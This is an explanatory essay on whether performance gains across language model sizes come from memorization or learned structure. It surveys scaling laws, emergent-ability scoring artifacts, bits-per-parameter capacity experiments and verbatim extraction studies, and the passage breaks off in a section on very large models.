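# Using performance trends across model sizes to tell memorization from learned structure

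## The argument from model size and what would make it sound

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit a large body of text called the training data. Developers often release families of models that share a design but differ in parameter count, from tens of millions to hundreds of billions, and the larger models usually answer more questions correctly. Some researchers take this as a sign that the larger models have learned regularities that carry over to new cases, while others think they have stored more of their training text. These interpretations lead to different expectations about questions outside the training data, and about what would happen if someone removed the relevant text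 before training.

A model that correctly completes "417 + 285 =" may be reproducing a sum from its training data, or it may have learned something like the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying, which works for any pair of numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, so a procedure takes far less space to store than a list of sums. No procedure yields the year in which some small company was founded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test built on obscure facts, estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits (nine yes-or-no answers), since a plausible range of 1500 to 2025 leaves some 500 candidates and nothing else about the company narrows them down much.

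Recall, or memorization, is answering from information stored about particular training examples. A learned structure is a regularity extracted from the training data that gives correct answers on cases the data doesn't contain. A model can only produce a founding year by recall, but it could produce a sum by recall or by using a learned structure, and a correct sum looks the same in both cases.

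### The premises, and a test for them

Written out, the argument from model size runs as follows.

1. Accuracy on the task rises with parameter count.
2. If the models answered by recall, accuracy would not rise in this way.
3. Therefore the models have learned a structure.

Usually nobody disputes the first premise, which is a measurement, so the argument depends on the second. The second can fail because a model has a limited capacity, which researchers often express in bits per parameter. A small model may have room for only part of what a large one retains, even when both trained on the same text. In that case, recall alone could also make performance rise with size. The premise still has some intuitive appeal because every model in the family had the same facts available, so it can seem that the extra parameters must be doing something other than storing them.

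It helps to drop the all-or-nothing form and ask how strongly the trend favours one explanation. Let T be the observed trend, S the hypothesis that the answers come from a learned structure, and M the hypothesis that they come from memorization. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(M\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(T\mid M)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(M)}.$$

The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. T favours S only if this ratio exceeds 1, meaning the trend is more likely under structure than under recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises with size on 90% of tasks that depend on structure and 80% of tasks that depend on recall. The ratio is then 1.125, and someone who began at even odds should end at 53% for structure. If the recall figure were 10%, they should end at 90%. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that P(T|M) is very small. Establishing that requires trying the test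 on tasks where the source of the answers is already known, such as random strings, which contain no structure to learn, or hidden rules with the test cases kept out of training.

Two things complicate this. First, T needs a definition, because "accuracy rises", "accuracy rises by equal steps per tenfold increase in size" and "accuracy sits at zero and then jumps" are different observations, each with its own ratio. Second, S and M can both be true of the same task, because a model may answer some questions one way and some the other.

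An early comparison suggests that the plain version of T does not separate the two hypotheses well. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested models of the GPT-3 family on a multiplication question (6 times 4) and a factual one (the first and second presidents of the United States). The loss on the correct answer, a measure of how little probability the model gives it, fell smoothly with parameter count for both. The intermediate stages were also similar. Mid-sized models favoured multiples of 4 and 6 before the largest settled on 24, and mid-sized models answered "George Washington" to both presidential questions before the largest told them apart. These are only two questions, and multiplication tables are so common in print that the models could have recalled 24 rather than calculated it.

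### One rise, two readings

The same ambiguity appears in work on much larger systems. In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model for molecules and proteins at 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using an otherwise identical recipe. With the larger model, exact matches rose from 79.45% to 94.09% for converting systematic chemical names into molecular formulas, from 56.35% to 65.07% for producing molecules from written descriptions, and from 72.75% to 77.94% for predicting the products of chemical reactions. Pei and colleagues suggest that these tasks benefit from compressing varied training data into "reusable factual and structural knowledge", and that extra parameters help with this.

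The phrase covers both hypotheses, and the results do not distinguish between them. A systematic chemical name specifies the atoms in the molecule, so a model could work out the formula by rule, but recalling a stored pair of name and formula would work equally well. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter test molecules and proteins out of the pretraining data. The comparison also covers only two model sizes, too few to show a curve, and the larger model did worse on some tests. On a small solubility dataset, the error rose from 0.810 to 1.240, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the noise of small datasets.

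Other researchers have interpreted this kind of rise as a sign that models are storing facts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, finds that accuracy on trivia questions answered without reference material rises with model size, and infers that the model uses some of its capacity to memorize facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats the relation between size and stored facts as regular enough to estimate a model's unpublished parameter count from its score.

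A subtler proposal uses the shape of the improvement as models grow. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced the large BIG-bench collection of language model tests, associates gradual, predictable improvement with tasks that have a large component of knowledge or memorization. Smooth improvement would then be a sign of recall, and a sudden jump a sign of something else. Versions of the abstract differ on what the tasks that jump have in common. In one, they often involve "a significant reasoning or algorithmic component", which would support the argument from size. In another, they often involve multiple steps or "brittle metrics", which would make the jump a product of the scoring.

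### What the loss curve contains

Behind most size trends lies a regularity in the loss. For ordinary text, the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described their final losses with a formula in the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

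$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The constant L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable even to someone with perfect knowledge of the language. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

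In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are L₀ = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With 300 billion training tokens, the size term is about 0.80 for a model of 100 million parameters, 0.36 for one of a billion and 0.16 for one of ten billion. The total loss falls from 2.74 to 2.31 to 2.11. Each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of the size term, a little over half, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before.

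The formula does not separate recall from structure. The loss is an average over all the text, including founding years and sums, and the size term shrinks whether the extra parameters hold more years or a better way of adding. A flattening curve does not show that a model has run out of things to memorize either, because the formula flattens near L₀ by construction. Leaving L₀ out distorts the fitted size exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the exponent fitted to six models of the public Pythia family differs almost twofold depending on whether L₀ is included.

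The formula is also inexact because it treats model size and data as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that raising both together lowers the loss by more than a sum of separate terms allows. The formula's errors are small in the middle of the range and reach several percent where model size and data are most out of balance, so the benefit of extra parameters at one amount of training text need not hold at another. Extrapolation is riskier still. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents two versions of the formula that both fit artificial data to within 1% of the optimum, yet their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss far beyond the measured range differ by a factor of about 75.

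### From loss to accuracy

Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. On a multiple-choice question, the score changes only when the correct option becomes the most probable one, so a model can give that option much more probability without scoring higher. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports an example from tests run in January 2024 on two older model families, OPT and Pythia. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used four-option exam, the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. If those losses refer to the correct answer and use natural logarithms, its typical probability nearly tripled, from about 4.5% to 12%, but was still too low to raise accuracy.

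Marín concludes that knowledge tasks hit a ceiling in these families while procedural tasks keep improving, since arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range. This is weak support for premise 2, because mathematics questions are an odd measure of stored facts and every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on them. Scores that low would look flat under either hypothesis. Gopher's scores on trivia, a task closer to pure recall, did rise with model size.

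A curve can also be flat because scores are already near the maximum. The smaller BioMatrix model produced chemically valid molecules almost every time in one of its two notations, so the larger model had little room to improve. A flat curve is informative only when scores are in the middle of the scale, where an improvement would have been visible.

All-or-nothing scoring also distorts the middle of the curve. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains how. Suppose the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has k tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^k (assuming that errors on different tokens are independent, which is not quite true). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. With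 a longer answer, accuracy stays near zero until p is higher and then climbs more steeply, so smooth improvement looks like a sudden gain.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether jumps in performance with model size depend on the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped under exact-match scoring but improved steadily when the same outputs were scored by counting wrong tokens. A larger test set showed that even the small models scored above chance on exact match, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

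This weakens the idea that a jump marks a learned structure, because the calculation is the same whether p comes from memorization or from learned structure. If each larger model recalled a long name a little more reliably, exact-match scoring would produce the same jump as it does for a long sum.

Later work has narrowed the claim that jumps are only a matter of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU performance still began to rise at a particular level of training loss when measured by the probability of the correct choice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the numerical criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% across four model sizes would fall below its threshold. By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from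 the Inside* had stated that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

Some of the jumps that remain depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The same two groups appeared under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size, as is usual, could see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the starting points. The successful models must have learned some structure, because stored sums of 35 digits do not supply the answers to sums of 40, yet the trend across sizes could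 still be sudden or gradual.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in ten training runs at each of several Pythia sizes, on tasks that included continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then jumped partway through training. In larger models, the jump came earlier and in more of the runs. They then took the attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier tokens feed into a prediction) from just after the jump and inserted them into the model from just before it. Most of the ability appeared immediately. For those tasks, the evidence of a learned structure comes from inserting the patterns, which needed only one model size.

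## Random strings and invented biographies, which can only be memorized

A model can predict a string of random tokens better than chance only by storing it, so if larger models predicted such strings better, that would count against the second premise of the argument from size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *How much do language models memorize?*, using a way of counting memorized bits that also works on ordinary text. Their main estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper received an honorable mention at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) call the estimate a "bold claim".

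### Counting memorized bits

The method starts from entropy, H(X), which is the average number of bits it takes to describe the data X. H(X | Y) is the number it still takes for someone who already has Y. Let Θ be the process that generates the data and Θ̂ the trained model. The information about the data that the trained model contains is then

$$\text{mem}(X,\hat\Theta) = H(X) - H(X\mid\hat\Theta).$$

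Some of this is information about the process in general. Morris and colleagues separate out the part that concerns only the particular dataset and call it unintended memorization:

$$\text{mem}_U(X,\hat\Theta,\Theta) = H(X\mid\Theta) - H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta).$$

Generalization is total memorization (mem) minus unintended memorization (mem_U). Suppose the training data include the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. Someone who can do arithmetic can compute the answer without any further bits, so the unintended memorization is zero however reliably the model produces it. A small company's founding year can't be computed, so all 9 or so of its bits count as unintended memorization.

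Entropies are averages over many possible datasets, whereas a researcher usually has one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore switch to the length of the shortest description of a particular passage. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but a standard compression method, arithmetic coding, comes close to a simple bound: a passage to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. They use a reference model θ to stand in for the true process. For a passage x and a trained model θ̂, unintended memorization becomes

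$$\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}}{p(x\mid\theta)}.$$

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference model, or zero if it saves none.

### How much fits

For random strings, the reference is exact because the experimenters know how they made the data. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a set of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, encoding the string with that model takes only 64 bits, so the model has memorized the other 640.

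Morris and colleagues trained small models of the GPT-2 design, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sets of strings of different sizes. In each model the total number of memorized bits rose as they added strings and then stopped rising. The height of that plateau is the model's capacity, and it grew in proportion to parameter count, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. With N parameters, the memorized total is approximately

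$$\min\{3.6\,N,\;H(X)\}.$$

This rule predicted the total with an average error of under 2% in experiments that varied string length or vocabulary size instead of the number of strings.

Individual models stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of precision per parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits held no extra data. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most data.

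If a set of random strings is too large for any of the models to memorize fully, the number of bits they memorize rises in direct proportion to model size, even though the strings have no structure to learn.

Morris and colleagues checked the paper's largest models, at 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, indirectly. They used the ratio of capacity to data size to predict how well someone could tell, from the loss on a passage, whether it had been in the training data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they chose three dataset sizes with predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 (50 is guessing), and observed 55, 71 and 96. For the smaller model, the middle prediction was off by nine points. The proportionality seems to hold roughly at these sizes, though nobody measured the models' capacity directly.

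### Real text and double descent

Ordinary text contains both one-off details and recurring patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated 64-token sequences from web pages. The reference was now a model trained on much more of the same text. With small training sets, the models memorized nearly everything. As the sets grew, unintended memorization rose until it reached the models' capacity and then fell, while predictions on new text improved.

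Between those two stages, predictions on new text got worse. This is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as model size or data size grows. The final fall began when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity, at around 100,000 sequences depending on the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store every sequence separately has to save space by sharing information between them, and that this shared information helps it predict new text.

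If that is right, a shortage of parameters can push a model towards learned structure. If a training set slightly exceeds a small model's capacity, a larger model has room to memorize all of it, so the extra parameters may bring more recall and less generalization, the reverse of what the argument from size assumes. Large commercial models usually train on far more data than they could memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues cite one that trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

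In the first version of their abstract, Morris and colleagues called the change from memorizing to generalizing "grokking". The word normally refers to a delay within one training run, in which the model memorizes its training examples but answers new ones badly, and only much later arrives at a general solution. An abstract on ICML's awards page defines it as "the onset of generalization long after overfitting". Morris and colleagues were comparing models trained on different amounts of data, and the conference version of their abstract omits the word.

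Models kept memorizing after they began to generalize, but mainly unusual passages. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could memorize, 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token.

### Invented people

Random strings are unlike anything a user would ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, came closer to ordinary knowledge by inventing people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, and wrote these into sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The employer also determined the city where the person worked. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and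 2 pronouns, so the information in one person, leaving aside the name, is

$$\log_2(67{,}200\times200\times300\times100\times263\times2)\approx47.6\text{ bits}.$$

In the invented biographies, no attribute helps predict another, apart from the city of work, and one person's attributes don't help predict anyone else's. A model can learn how biographies are worded and which universities exist, but it can only memorize which university each person attended.

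Allen-Zhu and Li computed the stored information from the loss on the tokens that carry facts, ignoring stock phrases. If a model's loss on one person's facts is 10 bits, it has stored 37.6 of the 47.6 bits. They also proved that a model with given losses must contain at least about this much information. Their full count also includes the names.

The result depends on the number of exposures, meaning how many times a fact occurs in training, in any wording. With 1,000 exposures of each fact, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The models ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters and the datasets from 10,000 to 10 million people. With 100 exposures, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate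 is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

Several other conditions lower the figure:

- Compressing the finished model to 4 bits per parameter cut it to 0.7. Compressing to 8 bits made almost no difference.
- At 100 exposures, gated layers, a component of the LLaMA and Mistral designs, reduced it by a factor of 1.3. At 1,000 exposures the designs performed about equally.
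- A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, lost a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 when measured against all its weights.
- Filling seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of other people, each too rare to learn, cut storage of the useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures, the models stored 1.3 times less than with 100 exposures and no such filler.

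Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced that twentyfold loss to twofold. Models with the same parameter count and the same number of exposures can therefore store very different numbers of facts, depending on what else was in the training data and how that data was marked.

A model that only memorizes can still answer reworded questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered nearly as many questions as expected from the facts they could complete in the original sentences. Only models at the limit of their capacity had a noticeable shortfall, a factor of 1.2. The wording of the training data mattered much more. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored the facts but could answer almost no questions about them. A held-out test has to withhold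 the answers, because rewording a question leaves its answer in the training data.

### Other measurements

Later experiments support the proportionality between capacity and parameter count better than they support any particular number of bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the capacity test with random labels on six sizes of a small model and found that capacity grew almost linearly, by only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits for each of its own parameters.

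The random strings in the adapter experiment also had a little structure to learn. Because the underlying models had learned from real text, they initially needed more than 704 bits to encode a random string. On one model, training an adapter reduced the bits needed per string from 1,068 to about 840 for random strings outside the training set, because the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens. A string counted as memorized only when it took fewer than 704 bits to encode.

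*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares the figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter and describes the methods as complementary. The amount of training may explain some of the gap. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings, so each string in a set of 16,000 came up about 128,000 times. In a set of 8 million, each string came up only about 250 times, and even their model had not filled its capacity by the end of training. Bits per parameter depends on the data and training as well as the model, so it is most useful for comparing models tested in the same way. Researchers have since used the biographies for such comparisons. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later part of the same series, compares model designs at 100 exposures, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests looped models, which reuse their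 layers.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found a similar trend for real-world facts. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on a table of 10 million companies and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size, and a line fitted to the small models predicted the largest model's capacity well. The models memorized almost nothing with fewer than 35 passes through the data, and more passes helped up to about 1,000. Lu and colleagues used a similar line for Wikidata, a public database, to estimate that storing its 15 billion facts in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact.

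Some of these facts followed from others, so the models could have saved space by not storing each one separately, but they mostly did not. Learning a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number took as much room as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them, which a model could have found by subtraction. Only closely matched attributes, such as a company's type and the code for that type, were easier to store together.

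Real facts are also less arbitrary than invented ones. The models could guess some attributes of companies they had never seen, such as the longitude when a company's name included a region. The kinds of facts that were easier to memorize were also easier to guess, so a score on real facts can reflect both recall and learned structure.

### A recall curve that looks like a new ability

Take ten million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 47.6 bits each, their attributes contain 476 million bits. A model with N parameters that stores 2 bits in each can hold the fraction

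$$f=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{2N}{476\text{ million}}\right\}.$$

How this appears in a test depends on how the model uses its space. It might store some people completely and others not at all, or it might store the same fraction f of every fact. In the second case, it would narrow the 200 possible birth cities to a shortlist of 200^(1−f) and guess among them. The table shows both cases for a series of models, each about three times the size of the one before.

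| Parameters | Bits stored | People stored completely | Birth cities right if storage is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| 7.5 million | 15 million | 3% | 0.6% |
| 24 million | 48 million | 10% | 0.9% |
| 75 million | 150 million | 32% | 2.7% |
| 238 million | 476 million | 100% | 100% |

Plotted against parameter count on an ordinary axis, the share of people stored completely rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. Size comparisons normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase covers the same distance. On that axis, the share stays near zero for the first two models, starts to climb at the third, and jumps 68 percentage points between the last two. If storage is instead spread evenly across people, accuracy is below 3% at 75 million parameters and perfect at 238 million. Each model stores exactly 2 bits per parameter, but someone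 who did not know where the data came from could easily mistake either curve for a new ability.

Real models probably fall between the two cases. Morris and colleagues found that models spread their memory evenly over random strings and unevenly over text. The example leaves out names, which would add about 4 bits per person, and assumes 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures and 1 bit per parameter, the curve would have the same shape and reach 100% at 476 million parameters.

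Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report such a jump in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

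Nor was the cause a lack of total space. The biographies contain some 15 million bits, and a model of 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. But when biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model of that size still scored near zero after about 3,000 exposures of each one. Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for space. Training favours whatever lowers the overall loss most per bit of capacity. For a fact, that benefit depends on how often it occurs. For web text, it shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. At some size the benefit from web text falls below the benefit from the facts, and since all the biographies are equally common, they become worth storing at the same moment. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size with exponent α, the threshold size is proportional to

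$$\left(\frac{1}{\text{frequency of the fact}}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the lowest frequency at which a model could learn a biography fell as a power law in model size, with a measured exponent of 1.15 against a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model about 1.8 times as large can learn facts half as common.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the biographies with a task that has a rule, calculating the slope of the line between two points. There were 99 million possible questions, too many for a 70-million-parameter model to store the answers one by one. Accuracy jumped with model size in much the same way. Recall and learned structure therefore both produced a jump in the same kind of model and mixture, and competition for space can explain both. A sudden jump alone seems to be little evidence for one over the other, with a likelihood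 ratio close to 1.

### Measuring structure in the data

A different approach is to ask how much structure the data contain in the first place. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

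where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and the second term is the part that stays random to this observer. For random strings the best program is a few lines that give every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero however many strings there are. A model trained on them can still fill its whole capacity.

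Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps. Under one rule the models quickly learned everything there was to learn, and under another they made no progress. Under a third, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

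That estimate can include memorization as well as learned structure in the sense of a rule that answers new cases. If a fixed set of invented people keeps reappearing in fresh sentences, the loss on their birth dates falls as the model memorizes the dates, and the area would include that fall.

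## Verbatim passages that larger models recite more often

Researchers can also look for memorized text in models trained on ordinary data. If a model is given the opening of a long passage and continues it word for word, it has probably memorized the passage, because most openings have many plausible continuations. Larger models usually do this for more passages, which is further evidence that recall alone can make a score rise with parameter count. However, models can also produce some of these passages without having memorized them.

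### The extraction test

In an extraction test, a researcher splits a passage from the training data into an opening and a continuation, often of 32 or 50 tokens each. The researcher gives the model the opening, and the model generates the most probable next token, one at a time, until its output is as long as the true continuation. The passage counts as extracted only if every token matches. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that are extracted.

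In practice, programs often choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability that a model produces the exact continuation. For a passage z with an opening of a tokens and a continuation of j tokens, this is

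$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}P(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of writing a 50-token continuation without a mistake. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the probability that the model writes its continuation verbatim, p_z, is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check that a fluent model can't reach this threshold by guessing, they tested the model on a novel published after its training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of the threshold.

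### Within families and between them

The best-known early result comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), in which Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that extraction from the GPT-Neo family grew log-linearly with parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size raised extraction by about the same amount. Extraction also grew with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the prompt.

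In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) extended the comparison to 20 models from six families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within families, the extraction rate rose with model size in a pattern they call near-log-linear. However, their graph has logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the rate by a constant factor. The curve may therefore be closer to a power law than to the log-linear rule.

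Differences between families were much larger, up to a hundredfold. StarCoder, which trained only on code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%, although its largest version has just 7 billion parameters. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training corpus. The difference between a small model from one family and a large model from another can therefore reflect their training data more than their size.

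Larger models also recited a higher proportion of ordinary prose. In the Pythia models, prose rose from 5.5% of recited passages at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, though code and other rigidly structured text still made up most of what they recited. In OpenLLaMA, prose rose from 21.9% at 3 billion to 28.1% at 13 billion.

### Two hundred books

Averages over a whole training set can hide large differences between individual works. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They define coverage as the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation above a chosen probability. The table gives coverage of two books for three models trained on Books3.

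| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |

Coverage of *Harry Potter* seems to rise steeply with model size, but the two Llama models, which are almost the same size, differ by 65 percentage points at the 1% threshold. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, doesn't rise with size, and at the 50% threshold the smallest model recites the most. Models of similar size from different developers also differ widely. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), 6% for Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) and 4% for DeepSeek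 V1 (67 billion).

Llama 3.1's average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, yet Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* by starting with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly feeding the model its own output. Popularity probably explains much of the difference between books, since other websites quote famous books, which adds extra copies to the training data. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that extraction rates correlate with popularity in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

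### Controlling the number of exposures

Training models of different sizes on the same passages, the same number of times, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the text came from public-domain books, and the rest from educational web pages. The book text included groups of 500 excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long, that appeared between 1 and 128 times.

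The smallest model needed about 64 exposures before it recited substantial stretches of an excerpt, the middle one about 32 and the largest about 16. After 128 exposures, the largest model could read 50 tokens and recite the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts. The middle model did this for three, and the smallest recited at most 7,000 tokens, for a single excerpt. With fewer than eight exposures, no model recited more than 50 tokens of any excerpt.

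On these figures, a model about 2.8 times as large needs half as many exposures. Gu and colleagues' invented biographies gave a similar pattern, with a factor of about 1.8. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might need only two or three exposures, though a power law fitted to their rounded figures gives nearly four. The 8-billion-parameter model's learning rate and other training settings also differed, so size may not account for all of its advantage.

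The trend depended on where the prompt began. The figures above come from prompts that start at the first token of an excerpt. When the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens later, the middle model recited slightly more than the largest, even after 128 exposures.

Xu and colleagues also trained models on excerpts with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text placed before the repeated part. Neither the smallest nor the largest model could then recite that part, but both had learned about it. Between 1 and 128 exposures, perplexity on the true continuation (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens under the model) fell from 41 to 16 for the smallest model and from 82 to 3.6 for the largest. An extraction test would show no trend across model sizes here, even though the larger model had learned much more about the passages. A failure to recite is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored nothing.

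Other abilities can also improve with model size when training limits recitation. Xu and colleagues trained another set of models with a method called Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never practises predicting them. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model's overlap with the true text stayed below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with over 0.95 for most excerpts under ordinary training. Yet accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, rose with size from 40% to 46% to 50%, almost exactly as in the ordinary models. This improvement did not depend on an ability to recite long passages, although Goldfish Loss does not prevent a model from storing facts.

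### Very large models

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, studied larger models by further training existing ones on English Wikipedia. They made four groups of 200 articles, trained the models on three of the groups one, four or six times, and used the fourth as a control. They then prompted the models with the start of each training sequence and tested whether they reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

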